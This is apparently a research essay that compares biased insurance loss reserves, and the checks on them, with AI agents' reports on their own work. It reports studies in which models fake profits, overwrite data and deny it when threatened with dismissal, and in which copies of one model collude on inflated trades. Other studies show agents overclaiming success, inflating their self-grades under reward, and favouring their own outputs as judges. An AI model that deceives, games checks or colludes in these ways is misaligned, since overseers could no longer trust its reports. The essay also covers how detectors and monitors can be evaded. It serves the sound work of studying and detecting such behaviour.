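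Selection can also make good checkers look bad. In its 1990 study of failed insurers, the American Academy of Actuaries knew who had signed the reserve opinion in 20 cases. Under-reserving had contributed to five of the 11 failures in which an actuary signed, but apparently to only one of the nine in which somebody else did. The Academy suggests this was because companies with doubtful reserves were more likely to call in an actuary.

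### Changes that insurers did not choose

Better evidence comes from differences in the checks that insurers did not choose. US states differ in who can sue an auditor for negligence. Some largely limit this right to the auditor's client. Others extend it to people the auditor knew would rely on the accounts, or to anyone whose reliance the auditor could reasonably have foreseen.

Gaver, Paterson and Pacini (2012), in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, studied 3,107 reserves from 1993 to 2004, comparing states that differed in how many people could sue an auditor. They included only private insurers that operated in a single state, partly so that people who wanted to sue would have little choice of court. Weak insurers under-reserved less in states where more people could sue the auditor.

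Under a stricter liability rule, an auditor risks more by accepting a low reserve. The rule doesn't make the insurer's claims easier to predict, and an insurer is unlikely to choose its home state because of it. The study is therefore more convincing than a comparison of insurers that hired different auditors. It also supports the idea that the threat of lawsuits explains why the Big Six pairs did well. The main doubt is that states with strict rules for auditors may also have strict insurance regulators.

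The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was another change from outside. The US Congress passed it after a series of accounting scandals, and it increased the legal risks for managers of listed companies that publish false accounts. Weiss and colleagues estimated how listed insurers' reserves changed afterwards, as a percentage of assets:

| Listed insurers | Matched sample | Full sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, outside actuary | +1.3 | +3.2 |
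| Weak, employed actuary | −0.2 (not significant) | +3.1 |
| Healthy, outside actuary | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| Healthy, employed actuary | +2.3 | +1.5 |

Weiss and colleagues emphasize the matched sample, in which the law seems to have helped weak insurers only if they had an outside actuary. But in the full sample, weak insurers raised their reserves by about the same amount whether their actuary was an outsider or an employee. The claim that employed actuaries blocked the law's effect therefore depends on the matched sample of weak insurers, which has just 455 observations.

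The law also appears to have made healthy insurers' reserves less accurate. These insurers were already reserving too much on average, and afterwards they reserved even more. Weiss and colleagues report that errors got larger among healthy listed insurers and smaller among weak ones. They cite a 2020 study by Ma and Pope that found the law had no effect on the accuracy of listed insurers' reserves, but the opposite changes in the two groups may have cancelled out in that study's overall average.

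The same caution applies to research on audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Hsu, Huang and Lai (2019), in *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics*, found more conservative reserves at insurers whose committees had more members, more accounting expertise and more meetings. A more conservative reserve reduces the error at an insurer that would otherwise reserve too little, but increases it at one that over-reserves to postpone tax. Boards also decide how to staff their committees, so a board's caution may explain both the committee's makeup and the conservative reserve.

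### The failures nobody can count

Regulators want checks on reserves mainly to prevent insurers from failing. In 1989, the American Academy of Actuaries sent questionnaires to state insurance departments about 153 insurers that had become insolvent between 1969 and 1987. It received 105 back, plus four about insolvencies in other years. The departments gave a cause for 79 of the failures and named under-reserving in 46 of them (58%). Mismanagement came next, with 32 mentions. (A failure could have several causes.)

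These figures show that low reserves often accompany failure, but not that managers set them low on purpose. A manager who honestly underestimates claims will set both prices and reserves too low, and an official reviewing the failure later could reasonably name either as the cause.

The study provides even less evidence on whether actuarial opinions work. In 81 of the 105 cases, nobody had given an opinion on the reserve, mostly because no rule required one at the time. Most surviving insurers in those years probably had no opinion either, so these cases don't show that the lack of one caused the failures.

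A sample of failures also leaves out every failure that an opinion prevented. Suppose that 100 insurers have dangerously low reserves and each must get an actuary's opinion. Eighty raise their reserves because the actuary insists, and survive. The other 20 fail. Someone who studied only the failures would see that all 20 had opinions and might conclude that opinions are useless, even though they had saved the other 80 insurers.

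The Academy acknowledges this problem and says it has only anecdotal evidence of prevented insolvencies. It still concludes that opinions by qualified actuaries help prevent failures. That may be right, but the Academy represents actuaries, so it was judging the value of its own members' work.

Researchers could, in principle, have run a better test by comparing the change in failure rates in states that began to require opinions with the change over the same period in states that had not yet done so. New York introduced its requirement in 1981, and about 23 other states followed at different times before 1990. But the test would have needed data on the insurers that survived, which the Academy's questionnaire did not collect. Also, only 82 insurers failed nationwide from 1982 to 1987, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

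### Independent Insurance: the actuaries never saw the claims

Case records can show how a check failed, but not how often this happens. Independent Insurance, a fast-growing UK insurer with 500,000 private policyholders, collapsed in June 2001. An outside actuarial firm, Watson Wyatt, had reviewed its reserves every year, and the company printed the firm's certificate in its accounts.

The *Final Notice* (2008) in which the UK's Financial Services Authority banned the former chairman Michael Bright from the industry describes what the actuaries didn't know. Independent's policy was to estimate the cost of every reported claim and update the estimate as soon as new information arrived. From about 1997, staff reviewing old claims increasingly entered reductions on the computer system at once but put increases on separate lists. They also kept new claims with large potential losses on whiteboards.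 A weekly report to Bright in July 1999 stated that "the savings have been input – the deficits are outstanding."

By April 2001, the lists held £35.3 million of increases and the whiteboards held £42.5 million of new estimates, none of which the actuaries received. The reserve was too low by more than the £77.8 million total, because Independent calculated its provision for unreported claims partly from its estimates for reported ones. If that provision had been half of the estimates for reported claims, for example, the reserve would have been another £38.9 million too low.

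By March 2000 the actuaries had raised concerns about the claim estimates and the pressure on claims staff. Bright promised a complete review and wrote in October that it was finished. According to the regulator, no such review took place. Bright also signed letters in March 2000 and March 2001 stating that all open claims had appropriate estimates.

Even with incomplete data, the actuaries calculated that Independent needed more than it had reserved. To close the gap, its managers bought reinsurance. The reinsurers would sign three further contracts in 2001 only if Independent paid them back through other agreements. Bright signed four of these side agreements on March 2. On March 5, he told the auditors in writing that there were none, and they approved the accounts the next day.

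The auditors and the board discovered the side agreements in May. Independent was then trying to raise $211 million from its shareholders, but the actuaries expressed "reservations" about its claims liabilities (Insurance Journal, 2001). The share issue never happened, and the company went into provisional liquidation within weeks. Its reported profit of £22 million for 2000 had been a loss (Insurance Journal, 2007). A jury convicted Bright and two other executives of conspiracy to defraud in 2007. The Independent's *Insurance chief Bright jailed for seven years* reports that the other two received sentences of four years and three years.

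The failure was in how information passed from the claims department to the actuaries. The actuarial firm, Watson Wyatt, was independent of the company, and nothing in the regulator's account suggests that its calculations were wrong. But the firm based its estimates on data that the managers had selected, and when it grew suspicious, it accepted the chairman's assurance that the problem was fixed.

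Opening some claim files would have been a better test than asking for a letter. An auditor who picks claims from the computer system and compares them with the paper files can find outdated estimates, but will miss any claim that exists only on a whiteboard. To find those claims, the auditor has to start from something outside the system, such as letters from customers or lawyers, and check whether each claim was entered.

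Many people inside the company could have revealed the practice, since staff maintained the lists and senior employees wrote memos about them. The judge said Bright had introduced a "fear factor" among managers, which may be why the actuaries didn't hear about the lists from anyone else.

### AmTrust: the actuaries' figure was not the published one

At AmTrust, a US insurer, the actuaries had the data and made their estimates, and the chief financial officer then changed the result. The *Complaint* (2020) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, covers the accounts for 2009 to 2015, when AmTrust's premiums grew from $1.2 billion to $6.8 billion.

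AmTrust's subsidiaries recorded reserves close to the estimates of the company's outside actuaries. When the company combined the subsidiaries' accounts into one set for investors, the chief financial officer, Ronald Pipoly, made his own estimate and adjusted the reserves to match it. The adjustments lowered the reserve every year.

| Year | Adjustment ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Reported reserve ($ million) | Running total as share of reserve |
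|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −31.9 | −31.9 | 1,091.9 | 2.9% |
| 2010 | −62.1 | −94.0 | 1,263.5 | 7.4% |
| 2011 | −96.1 | −190.0 | 1,879.2 | 10.1% |
| 2012 | −73.8 | −263.8 | 2,426.4 | 10.9% |
| 2013 | −74.2 | −74.2 | 4,368.2 | 1.7% |
| 2014 | −23.3 | −97.5 | 5,664.2 | 1.7% |
| 2015 | −227.4 | −325.0 | 7,208.4 | 4.5% |

(The running total starts again in 2013, when Pipoly changed the way he recorded the adjustments. The shares are derived from the complaint's figures.)

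Pipoly checked that the final figure was within the outside actuaries' range. It always was, but it was almost always below their central estimate. The range widened as the company grew, from over $400 million in 2013 to over $900 million in 2015, so managers could make larger adjustments without failing the check. If the central estimate was in the middle of the range, the 2015 reserve could have been $450 million below it and still have passed.

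A lower figure may have been justified. Pipoly said that AmTrust had started to handle more claims itself instead of paying other firms to do so, and that management expected this to reduce costs. But according to the SEC, Pipoly did not know whether the actuaries had already allowed for those savings. If an actuary's estimate is 100 after subtracting 5 for cheaper handling, a manager who subtracts another 5 for the same reason reports 95 and counts the saving twice.

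Nobody else at AmTrust reviewed the adjustments, and Pipoly kept no documents to support them. The SEC alleged negligence rather than deliberate fraud. Its case was about disclosure and record-keeping, so the SEC did not have to show that the reserves turned out too low. Carrier Management (2020) reported that AmTrust and Pipoly agreed to pay a combined $10.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

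At AmTrust, the process failed at the last step, between the actuaries' estimate and the figure investors saw. A more independent actuary would not have helped, because the adjustments came after the actuaries had finished. AmTrust needed a written reason for each departure from the actuaries' estimate and a second person to review it.

The adjustments also never appeared in the accounts that AmTrust's US subsidiaries filed with state regulators. Those accounts contained reserves close to the outside actuaries' estimates, so a regulator who compared the two would have found little to question. Researchers who measure bias from Schedule P use the same accounts, so they would have counted none of the $325 million.

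## How far do the insurance findings apply to AI agents?

The insurance findings are a better guide to the direction of bias in an AI agent's estimates than to its size. Insurers and agents both produce figures that affect how others treat them, but they differ in what restrains them and in how soon the actual results are known.

| | Insurer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a favorable estimate? | The company, and managers whose pay depends on profit | The developer, who keeps a customer; training may also have rewarded the model for such reports |
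| Do outsiders know the incentive? | Partly, from tax rates, pay disclosures and regulatory limits | Rarely, because developers publish little about what their graders reward |
| How long does settlement take? | Months to decades | Often minutes, but the hours saved on a single job never settle |
| What records exist? | Claim files and payment data that the insurer keeps itself | A transcript that software records as the agent works |
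| Who pays for a biased estimate? | The insurer, its managers and sometimes its auditor | Mostly the principal |
| Does the reporter still exist at settlement? | Usually, although the managers may have left | The run has ended, and the developer may have replaced the model |

Quick settlement and automatic records make an agent's bias easier to find. But an agent has less to lose from the discovery, because its run has usually ended by then.

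### Why the findings might carry over

The argument applies wherever the reward depends on a report and checks miss some false reports. Both conditions hold in training whenever the grader uses the model's report and can't verify all of it.

Bias can arise even if nobody trains on the reports. Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent that work equally well, but their estimates of hours saved differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 10%. If the developer releases the version with the highest reported savings, that version's estimates will be about 15% too high on average. Similarly, an insurer that underestimates its claims can charge less and attract more customers.

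### Why they might not

Insurers answer to courts and regulators, and their customers can remember misconduct. Michael Bright of Independent Insurance went to prison, and financially weak insurers under-reserved less in states where more people could sue the auditor. An AI model has no money or liberty to lose, so a penalty can change its behavior only if the developer learns of the bias and retrains the model. This is a reason to expect more bias from AI agents than from insurers. For the same reason, remedies that rely on lawsuits may not work on an AI checker.

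A more serious objection is that nobody knows what a model is optimizing for. Bradford and Logue could calculate an insurer's tax gain to the cent, and so predict the direction of its errors. The agents that AI Digest observed didn't all err in the same direction. Several Claude models reported successes they hadn't had, while Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its own misplaced clicks on software bugs and gave up. If a model's training rewarded something unexpected, an operator could adjust its estimates in the wrong direction.

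Copies of one model may also share the same error. If one agent's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n reports has a standard error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If s is 20 hours, the average of 400 independent reports has a standard error of one hour. If ρ is 0.25, the standard error rises to about ten hours, roughly what four independent reports would give.

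Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies predict whether coding agents would succeed at 100 tasks. Before any work began, the three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test of bookkeeping for digital currencies, found the same pattern of failure in every family of models. Subtracting the average, as researchers do with insurers, would hide an error that all the models share.

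### What is easier to check in AI

Operators can measure a shared error if they know the right answers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* checked in advance that a model given only the relevant files reported each planted defect, and that it stopped doing so once the defect was removed. When an agent missed one, the researchers could be fairly sure that the defect was not too obscure to find. The equivalent in insurance would be an open claim whose final cost the examiner already knew.

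An operator can also give an agent the same database migration a hundred times and change only what the agent expects to gain. Insurance researchers have no equivalent, since they can't rerun 2006 with a different tax rate. Good or bad luck in the migration is the same in every run, so it can't be mistaken for bias.

These advantages depend on agents behaving the same way in tests as they do in real work. Africa and Ting (2025) note in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that frontier models are getting better at recognizing when someone is evaluating them. An agent that recognized a planted task could report accurately only on that task.

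### Keeping a company's books

Models that keep accounts make many errors that have nothing to do with incentives. In AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research group Penrose, models had to close the books of a real software company month by month for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, because early mistakes led to further ones.

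An insurer's errors carry over from year to year in a similar way. But the 15% is not evidence of bias, because it measures the size of the errors rather than their direction, and nothing in the test favored a higher or lower balance.

Newer models also did poorly. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 tasks that included accruing expenses, which means entering an estimate for bills that haven't arrived yet and is the closest thing in ordinary bookkeeping to setting a loss reserve. The best model solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, and no model solved more than 2.6% in all eight. The paper was published in July 2026, before the current models came out. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, the amounts were nearly always right, and most of the remaining errors were in judgments such as which account to use.

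*FinBalance* (2026) comes closest to comparing a report with the records behind it. It compared the balance sheet that a model reported with one rebuilt from the model's own entries. The best of six models reported an exactly correct balance sheet for 46% of the records. Sometimes the entries were right but the model added them up wrongly. At AmTrust, the published reserve also differed from the figures beneath it, but because the chief financial officer had changed it by hand. A gap between records and report is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a motive.

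### Running a business under pressure

Models behave differently when their position depends on the figure they report. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager and report five years of results to the board. Each model was warned in its instructions that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal. Each did the task five times.

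| Year | Company's true result | Reports with a faked profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 of 20 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 of 20 |

In 23 of the 31 cases of faking, the model also overwrote the raw data, so an auditor who compared the report with the company's files would have found nothing wrong. When Lu and colleagues later asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them.

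The accurate reports for 2020 and 2021 show that the models could do the task. But a model has no reason to fake a profit in a profitable year, so a better comparison would be a year with a loss but no threat of dismissal. The models date from 2025, and their instructions indicated that they might not be fully monitored.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in a simulated coffee trade with six firms, each run by an AI agent. When the agents were told only to maximize net income, they committed no misconduct in 90 simulated days. The researchers then gave two competing coffee roasters a target that no model had reached in a 30-day run without pressure, and threatened to replace any agent that missed it.

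GPT-6 Astra ran one coffee roaster with a revenue target of $20,000. It proposed that the roaster and a second one swap 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, so that each could book $30,000 of sales. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the second roaster, the two firms made such a trade in every run, at about 60 times the market price. The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated swap for each model that ran the second roaster.

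| Second roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, stock valued at purchase price | Profit target, stock revalued at market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluing the stock at the end of the period works like an outside estimate of a reserve, because it replaces the firm's own figure with one based on other evidence. It made inflated swaps rare, but the two copies of GPT-6 Astra still influenced it. They stopped selling their better coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would allow.

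Under the revenue target, the agents made inflated swaps in all three runs without a warning, and in none when one sentence warned them that an outside auditor would review every trade. They then pursued the target by selling real coffee below cost. The first roaster's average result fell from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065, and its average revenue still missed the target. Stein's managers also raise this year's figures by making worse business decisions, and an audit of the accounts would not catch those decisions.

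These counts are rough because each condition had three runs. The instructions told the agents that every other measure was irrelevant and left the method up to them, which they could have read as permission. The simulator kept the ledger, so the agents could influence the figure only through their trades, whereas an insurer estimates its own reserve.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares models' behavior with and without an incentive to misbehave, a comparison that Lu and colleagues' test lacks. In one of its economic scenarios, eight models never broke the rules without the incentive, but broke them in 22% to 67% of cases with it, depending on the model. The paper is about rule-breaking, though, not biased estimates.

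### Forecasting their own success

A forecast of the quality of one's own work resembles a loss reserve more closely than a ledger does. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks and asked them to forecast their scores on hidden test cases. All 14 overestimated their scores, by an average of 21 points out of 100. The models also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the score. The score fell below the range in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%. If the errors were random, the misses would be split more evenly.

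The agents expected their work to do 5.5 points worse on the hidden cases than on the examples they could see, but it did 18 points worse. Like an actuary who projects future claims from past payments, they were predicting new cases from ones they had already seen. Telling them to check more carefully did not improve their scores, because they checked against the same examples. In half the runs, the agent mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as in the rest. An operator shouldn't assume that an agent has adjusted its figure for a risk just because its report mentions it.

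Kaddour and colleagues found similar overconfidence in older models. GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work by another copy of itself and estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the work succeeded. When the researchers told the reviewers to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about as much for good work as for bad, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

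Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that some models became less overconfident after seeing that they had failed, while others did not. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task.

Agents sometimes underrate themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too long, which makes the agents look slower than they are. In an earlier trial, Claude Fable 5 expected a skilled professional to need about four times as long as it would need itself. Estimates of hours saved depend on this kind of comparison, but the study timed only the agents, so it can't show whether the factor of four is right.

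### Miscalibration or a response to reward?

These tests did not reward the models for high forecasts, so the errors look like miscalibration, meaning that a model's estimates are systematically off even when nothing depends on them. The errors could also come from a habit that training once rewarded, since such a habit can persist after the reward is gone. Researchers have to change the reward to tell these two explanations apart.

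Africa and Ting trained two small models to complete a task and then grade their own answers. In one group, the model's grade was its reward, while in the other, the reward came from an outside measure and the grade had no effect on it. On a summarization task, the grades exceeded the outside measure by about 0.92 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the first group and by 0.55 in the second.

The 0.55 is miscalibration, and the other 0.37 comes from the reward, but not all of the 0.37 is more generous grading. A model that can reward itself has little reason to learn the task, and one of the models scored about 0.05 on the outside measure, compared with 0.20 when that measure set the reward. The 0.55 may also be exaggerated, because the outside measure counts words shared with a reference summary and gives even good summaries low scores.

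Inflation was much smaller when there was a clear right answer. In a task that involved judging whether film reviews were positive, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero otherwise. Insurers likewise have the most freedom to choose a convenient reserve when claims are hardest to predict.

Models may respond less to a reward they have to infer. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and distorted reports on what had influenced their answers. When the models were shown the payoff of each report, they nearly always chose the one with the highest payoff. They told the truth when the audits did not depend on the report, and understated the influences when the audits did. When the models had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often.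 A test that states the reward may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves in ordinary work, where it has to infer the reward.

### An experiment modeled on the insurance studies

The business simulations reward only higher figures, so they can't show whether an agent's bias would reverse if lower figures were rewarded. Researchers could test this by giving agents an insurer's job. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment they could build on. An agent reads a case file and estimates a balance, such as what a manufacturer should set aside for warranty repairs. The evidence in each case supports one estimate. A follow-up message may then call the agent's estimate too high or too low.

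The new experiment would replace that message with a reward. Researchers would simulate several hundred tables of past claim payments using a process they control, so they would know the correct reserve for each. Agents would then estimate the reserves under different conditions.

| What varies | Conditions | Result that would count against the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the reward | A low reserve pays, a high reserve pays, or neither does | The estimates are equally wrong, in the same direction, in all three |
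| Distance from a threshold | An accurate reserve misses a bonus by 2%, 10% or 40% | The bias is the same at every distance |
| Independence of the checker | No checker, a copy of the agent that sees only its summary, or a different checker with the payment data | The bias is the same whoever checks |

Suppose the correct reserve is 94.5, and the agents' average estimate is 90 with no reward, 84 when they are rewarded for a low reserve, and 96 when they are rewarded for a high one. The miscalibration is then −4.5, and the reward moves the estimate by 6 in either direction. An operator who looked only at the agents rewarded for a high reserve would see an error of 1.5 and might think them nearly unbiased.

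Every condition would use the same tables, so luck with claims would cancel out. If an agent's estimates for the same table vary by 10% from run to run, researchers using 400 tables could measure the difference between two conditions with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. They would also assign the checkers at random, whereas insurers choose their own.

A finding that checkers make no difference would be hard to interpret, because a checker built on a similar model might share the agent's miscalibration. The agents with no reward would help, since a checker that leaves their errors in place but removes the extra 6 from the rewarded agents' errors is still reducing the incentive's effect.

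Researchers should run the experiment both with the reward stated in the instructions and with models that have learned it in training without being told. If the bias appeared only when the instructions stated the reward, the agents might be doing what they thought the operator wanted. The insurance findings would then be weak evidence about agents whose operators ask only for an accurate estimate.

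## Can an AI agent's report be checked against the record of its work?

An operator can check most of an agent's claims about its past actions against the transcript, but claims about how well the work will hold up need a different kind of check. In both cases, a checker with the same misunderstandings as the agent will tend to miss the same mistakes.

### Checking one claim at a time

A careful checker splits the report into separate claims and finds the tool results in the transcript that bear on each one. The checker then asks whether those results cover everything the agent claimed, were obtained under the conditions it mentioned, and apply to the final version of the work.

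Suppose an agent has to convert 40 tests from an old testing tool to a new one. It converts 39, can't get the last one to work, and deletes it. It runs the remaining tests, which all pass, and then edits a settings file that they all use. Its report makes five claims:

| Claim | What the transcript contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests converted" | A command that deleted one of the 40 | Contradicted |
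| "All tests pass" | A run in which 39 tests passed, before the last edit | Not supported for the final version |
| "I removed the old tool" | A final list of installed programs without it | Supported |
| "The new tests cover the same cases" | Only parts of the old tests, because the log cut off long outputs | Unresolved |
| "Test runs will take half as long" | Nothing that could settle it yet | Unresolved until later |

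Test results alone would not reveal the deletion, because a deleted test can't fail. The checker has to start from the original list of 40. The second claim may be true, but Yang and colleagues would count it as unfaithful, like the first, because the agent's evidence comes from an earlier version. In one of their real cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", but someone had merged the user's pull request over an hour before the agent created the fix.

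The transcript isn't completely independent of the agent, because the agent chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to keep. One agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". Those lines showed that the tool had checked 236 files, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Independent Insurance's actuaries had a similar problem, since they worked from data that managers had selected. In the agent's case, the operator can run the tool again and read the full output.

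Checking a report's claims can't reveal what the report leaves out, such as the unread files that some agents on OverclaimBench never mentioned. To catch omissions, the checker also has to list the failed commands, deleted files and unread material in the transcript, then see whether the report mentions them.

### How well a program can do this

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that uses the model GPT-6 Astra. The checker receives a report and the records from before it, but not the user's later complaints. It looks for the kinds of errors that the researchers had found in claims that agents later admitted were wrong. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

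They used 419 reports from everyday coding and scored both methods on 2,356 claims in 409 of them. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms in one score. FaithDetector flagged 463 claims, of which 421 (90.9%) really were unfaithful. This share is its precision. Its recall, the share of unfaithful claims that it flagged, was 421 of 484, or 87.0%. The F1 score combines the two:

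F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 88.9% for the unfaithful claims. The same calculation gives 97.2% for the faithful claims, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Macro-F1 is a better measure than the share of correct verdicts because most claims are faithful. A detector that called every claim faithful would judge 79% of the claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be 44%.

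FaithDetector's lead of 12.6 points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5) comes mainly from missing fewer unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, which the simple request missed.

The score covers only claims that the researchers could settle from the records, so FaithDetector would probably do worse on a full report that also contains claims the records can't settle. The researchers scored the detector against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with it. The reports came from public projects, so the results may not hold inside companies. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

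Some false alarms occur because the checker is too strict. FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. But the installation had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. Someone therefore has to review the alarms before acting on them.

### Checking the outcome

An outcome check tests the work against a success condition that the operator wrote beforehand, without relying on the agent's report. For the database migration, the operator could require that both databases hold the same number of customers, that 10,000 randomly chosen records match in every field, and that last month's invoices add up to the same total. Writing the condition in advance keeps anyone from choosing a test that the finished work happens to pass. The operator should also hide from the agent which records will be checked, because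 the agent could otherwise get those 10,000 right and neglect the rest.

Kumar and colleagues used outcome checks to find the 64 false claims of success described earlier. A program scored the final state of each desktop task without relying on the agent's claims. The checks also found 23 tasks that the agent had solved without ever claiming success.

But a successful outcome doesn't make the report accurate. All 39 converted tests might pass in the final version, and the claim to have converted 40 would still be false. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the work and the report separately.

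An outcome check also covers only the conditions its author thought of. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make sure database tables had the right indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the code skipped tables that already had a certain kind of key, and the tests had not shown that those tables would get their indexes.

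When nobody can write a good success condition, the transcript may still contain warning signs. Kumar and colleagues found phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. They combined these phrases with other signs, such as how much the agent wrote and how the screen changed, into an alarm that can go off during a run. It detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and gave false alarms in about 7% of successful runs. Much of the signal comes from failing agents writing more. Among finished runs, the amount of text alone predicted failure almost as well as the full set of signs. Since the alarm missed more than half of the failures, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a run succeeded.

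### Estimates that settle later

The right check depends on what the agent is claiming and when the truth becomes known:

| Kind of claim | Example | Check | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past action | "I ran every test" | Transcript | Immediately |
| Present state | "The new database contains every customer" | Outcome check | Immediately |
| Forecast | "It will cope with the December rush" | Second estimate now, actual result later | December |
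| Comparison with something that never happened | "This saved 150 hours" | Check of the inputs; randomized study for the average | Never for a single job |

The operator should store each forecast where the agent can't alter it, then compare it with the result at settlement. Schedule P serves this purpose for insurers. Once enough forecasts have settled, the operator can see whether the agent usually errs in the same direction.

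Checking the inputs to an estimate can narrow a dispute about it, even if the dispute is never fully settled. Suppose the agent estimated 150 hours by assuming a person would need 90 minutes for each of 100 conversion scripts. A search of the files can show how many scripts there were. If there were only 60, the same assumption gives 90 hours. The 90 minutes per script is still a judgment, and somebody other than the agent should make it.

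### When a model checks its own work

People can't read every transcript, so operators often have a language model check them, sometimes the same model that did the work. Asking the agent about its own conduct is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models did not reliably report their own conduct when asked.

A model judges its own work better in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code and rate how likely it was to be correct. They measured how often a working piece of code got a higher rating than a faulty one:

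| Where the model rated its code | Working code rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 99% |
| Later in the same conversation | 92% |
| In the same reply that contained the code | 89% |

The ratings that matter for catching errors, those of faulty code, rose most. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after reading a malicious instruction. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias seems to come from continuing the conversation in which the model did the work, so an operator can avoid most of it by starting a new one. However, the tests used short tasks and models from 2025 or earlier.

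Models can still prefer their own answers in a new conversation. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

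The measure is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. For example, if a model ranks its answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the difference is 2. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the models' names reduced that average by less than 0.1. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was about half as large.

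Objective criteria don't reliably prevent models from favoring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass automated tests, and counted how often they said yes about code that had failed. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own code as about code from unrelated models. The ratio was about six for another OpenAI model, below two for two Claude models, and close to one for several others.

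A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio would be 20 if, for example, GPT-5 wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models'. On a separate test of following instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

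### Favoritism or a shared mistake?

A model that misreads a question will probably answer it wrongly, then misread it again when grading the answer. Its leniency is not necessarily favoritism, because it may be equally lenient toward anyone who made the same mistake. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how judges treated their own wrong answers and those of other models, much of the apparent self-preference disappeared. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studied judges' preferences for models from their own family, warns that a simple comparison can also confuse bias with differences in quality.

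*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list. The judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know which model had made a selection. But they gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues found little effect from similar statements about code, so the effect of labels may depend on the task.

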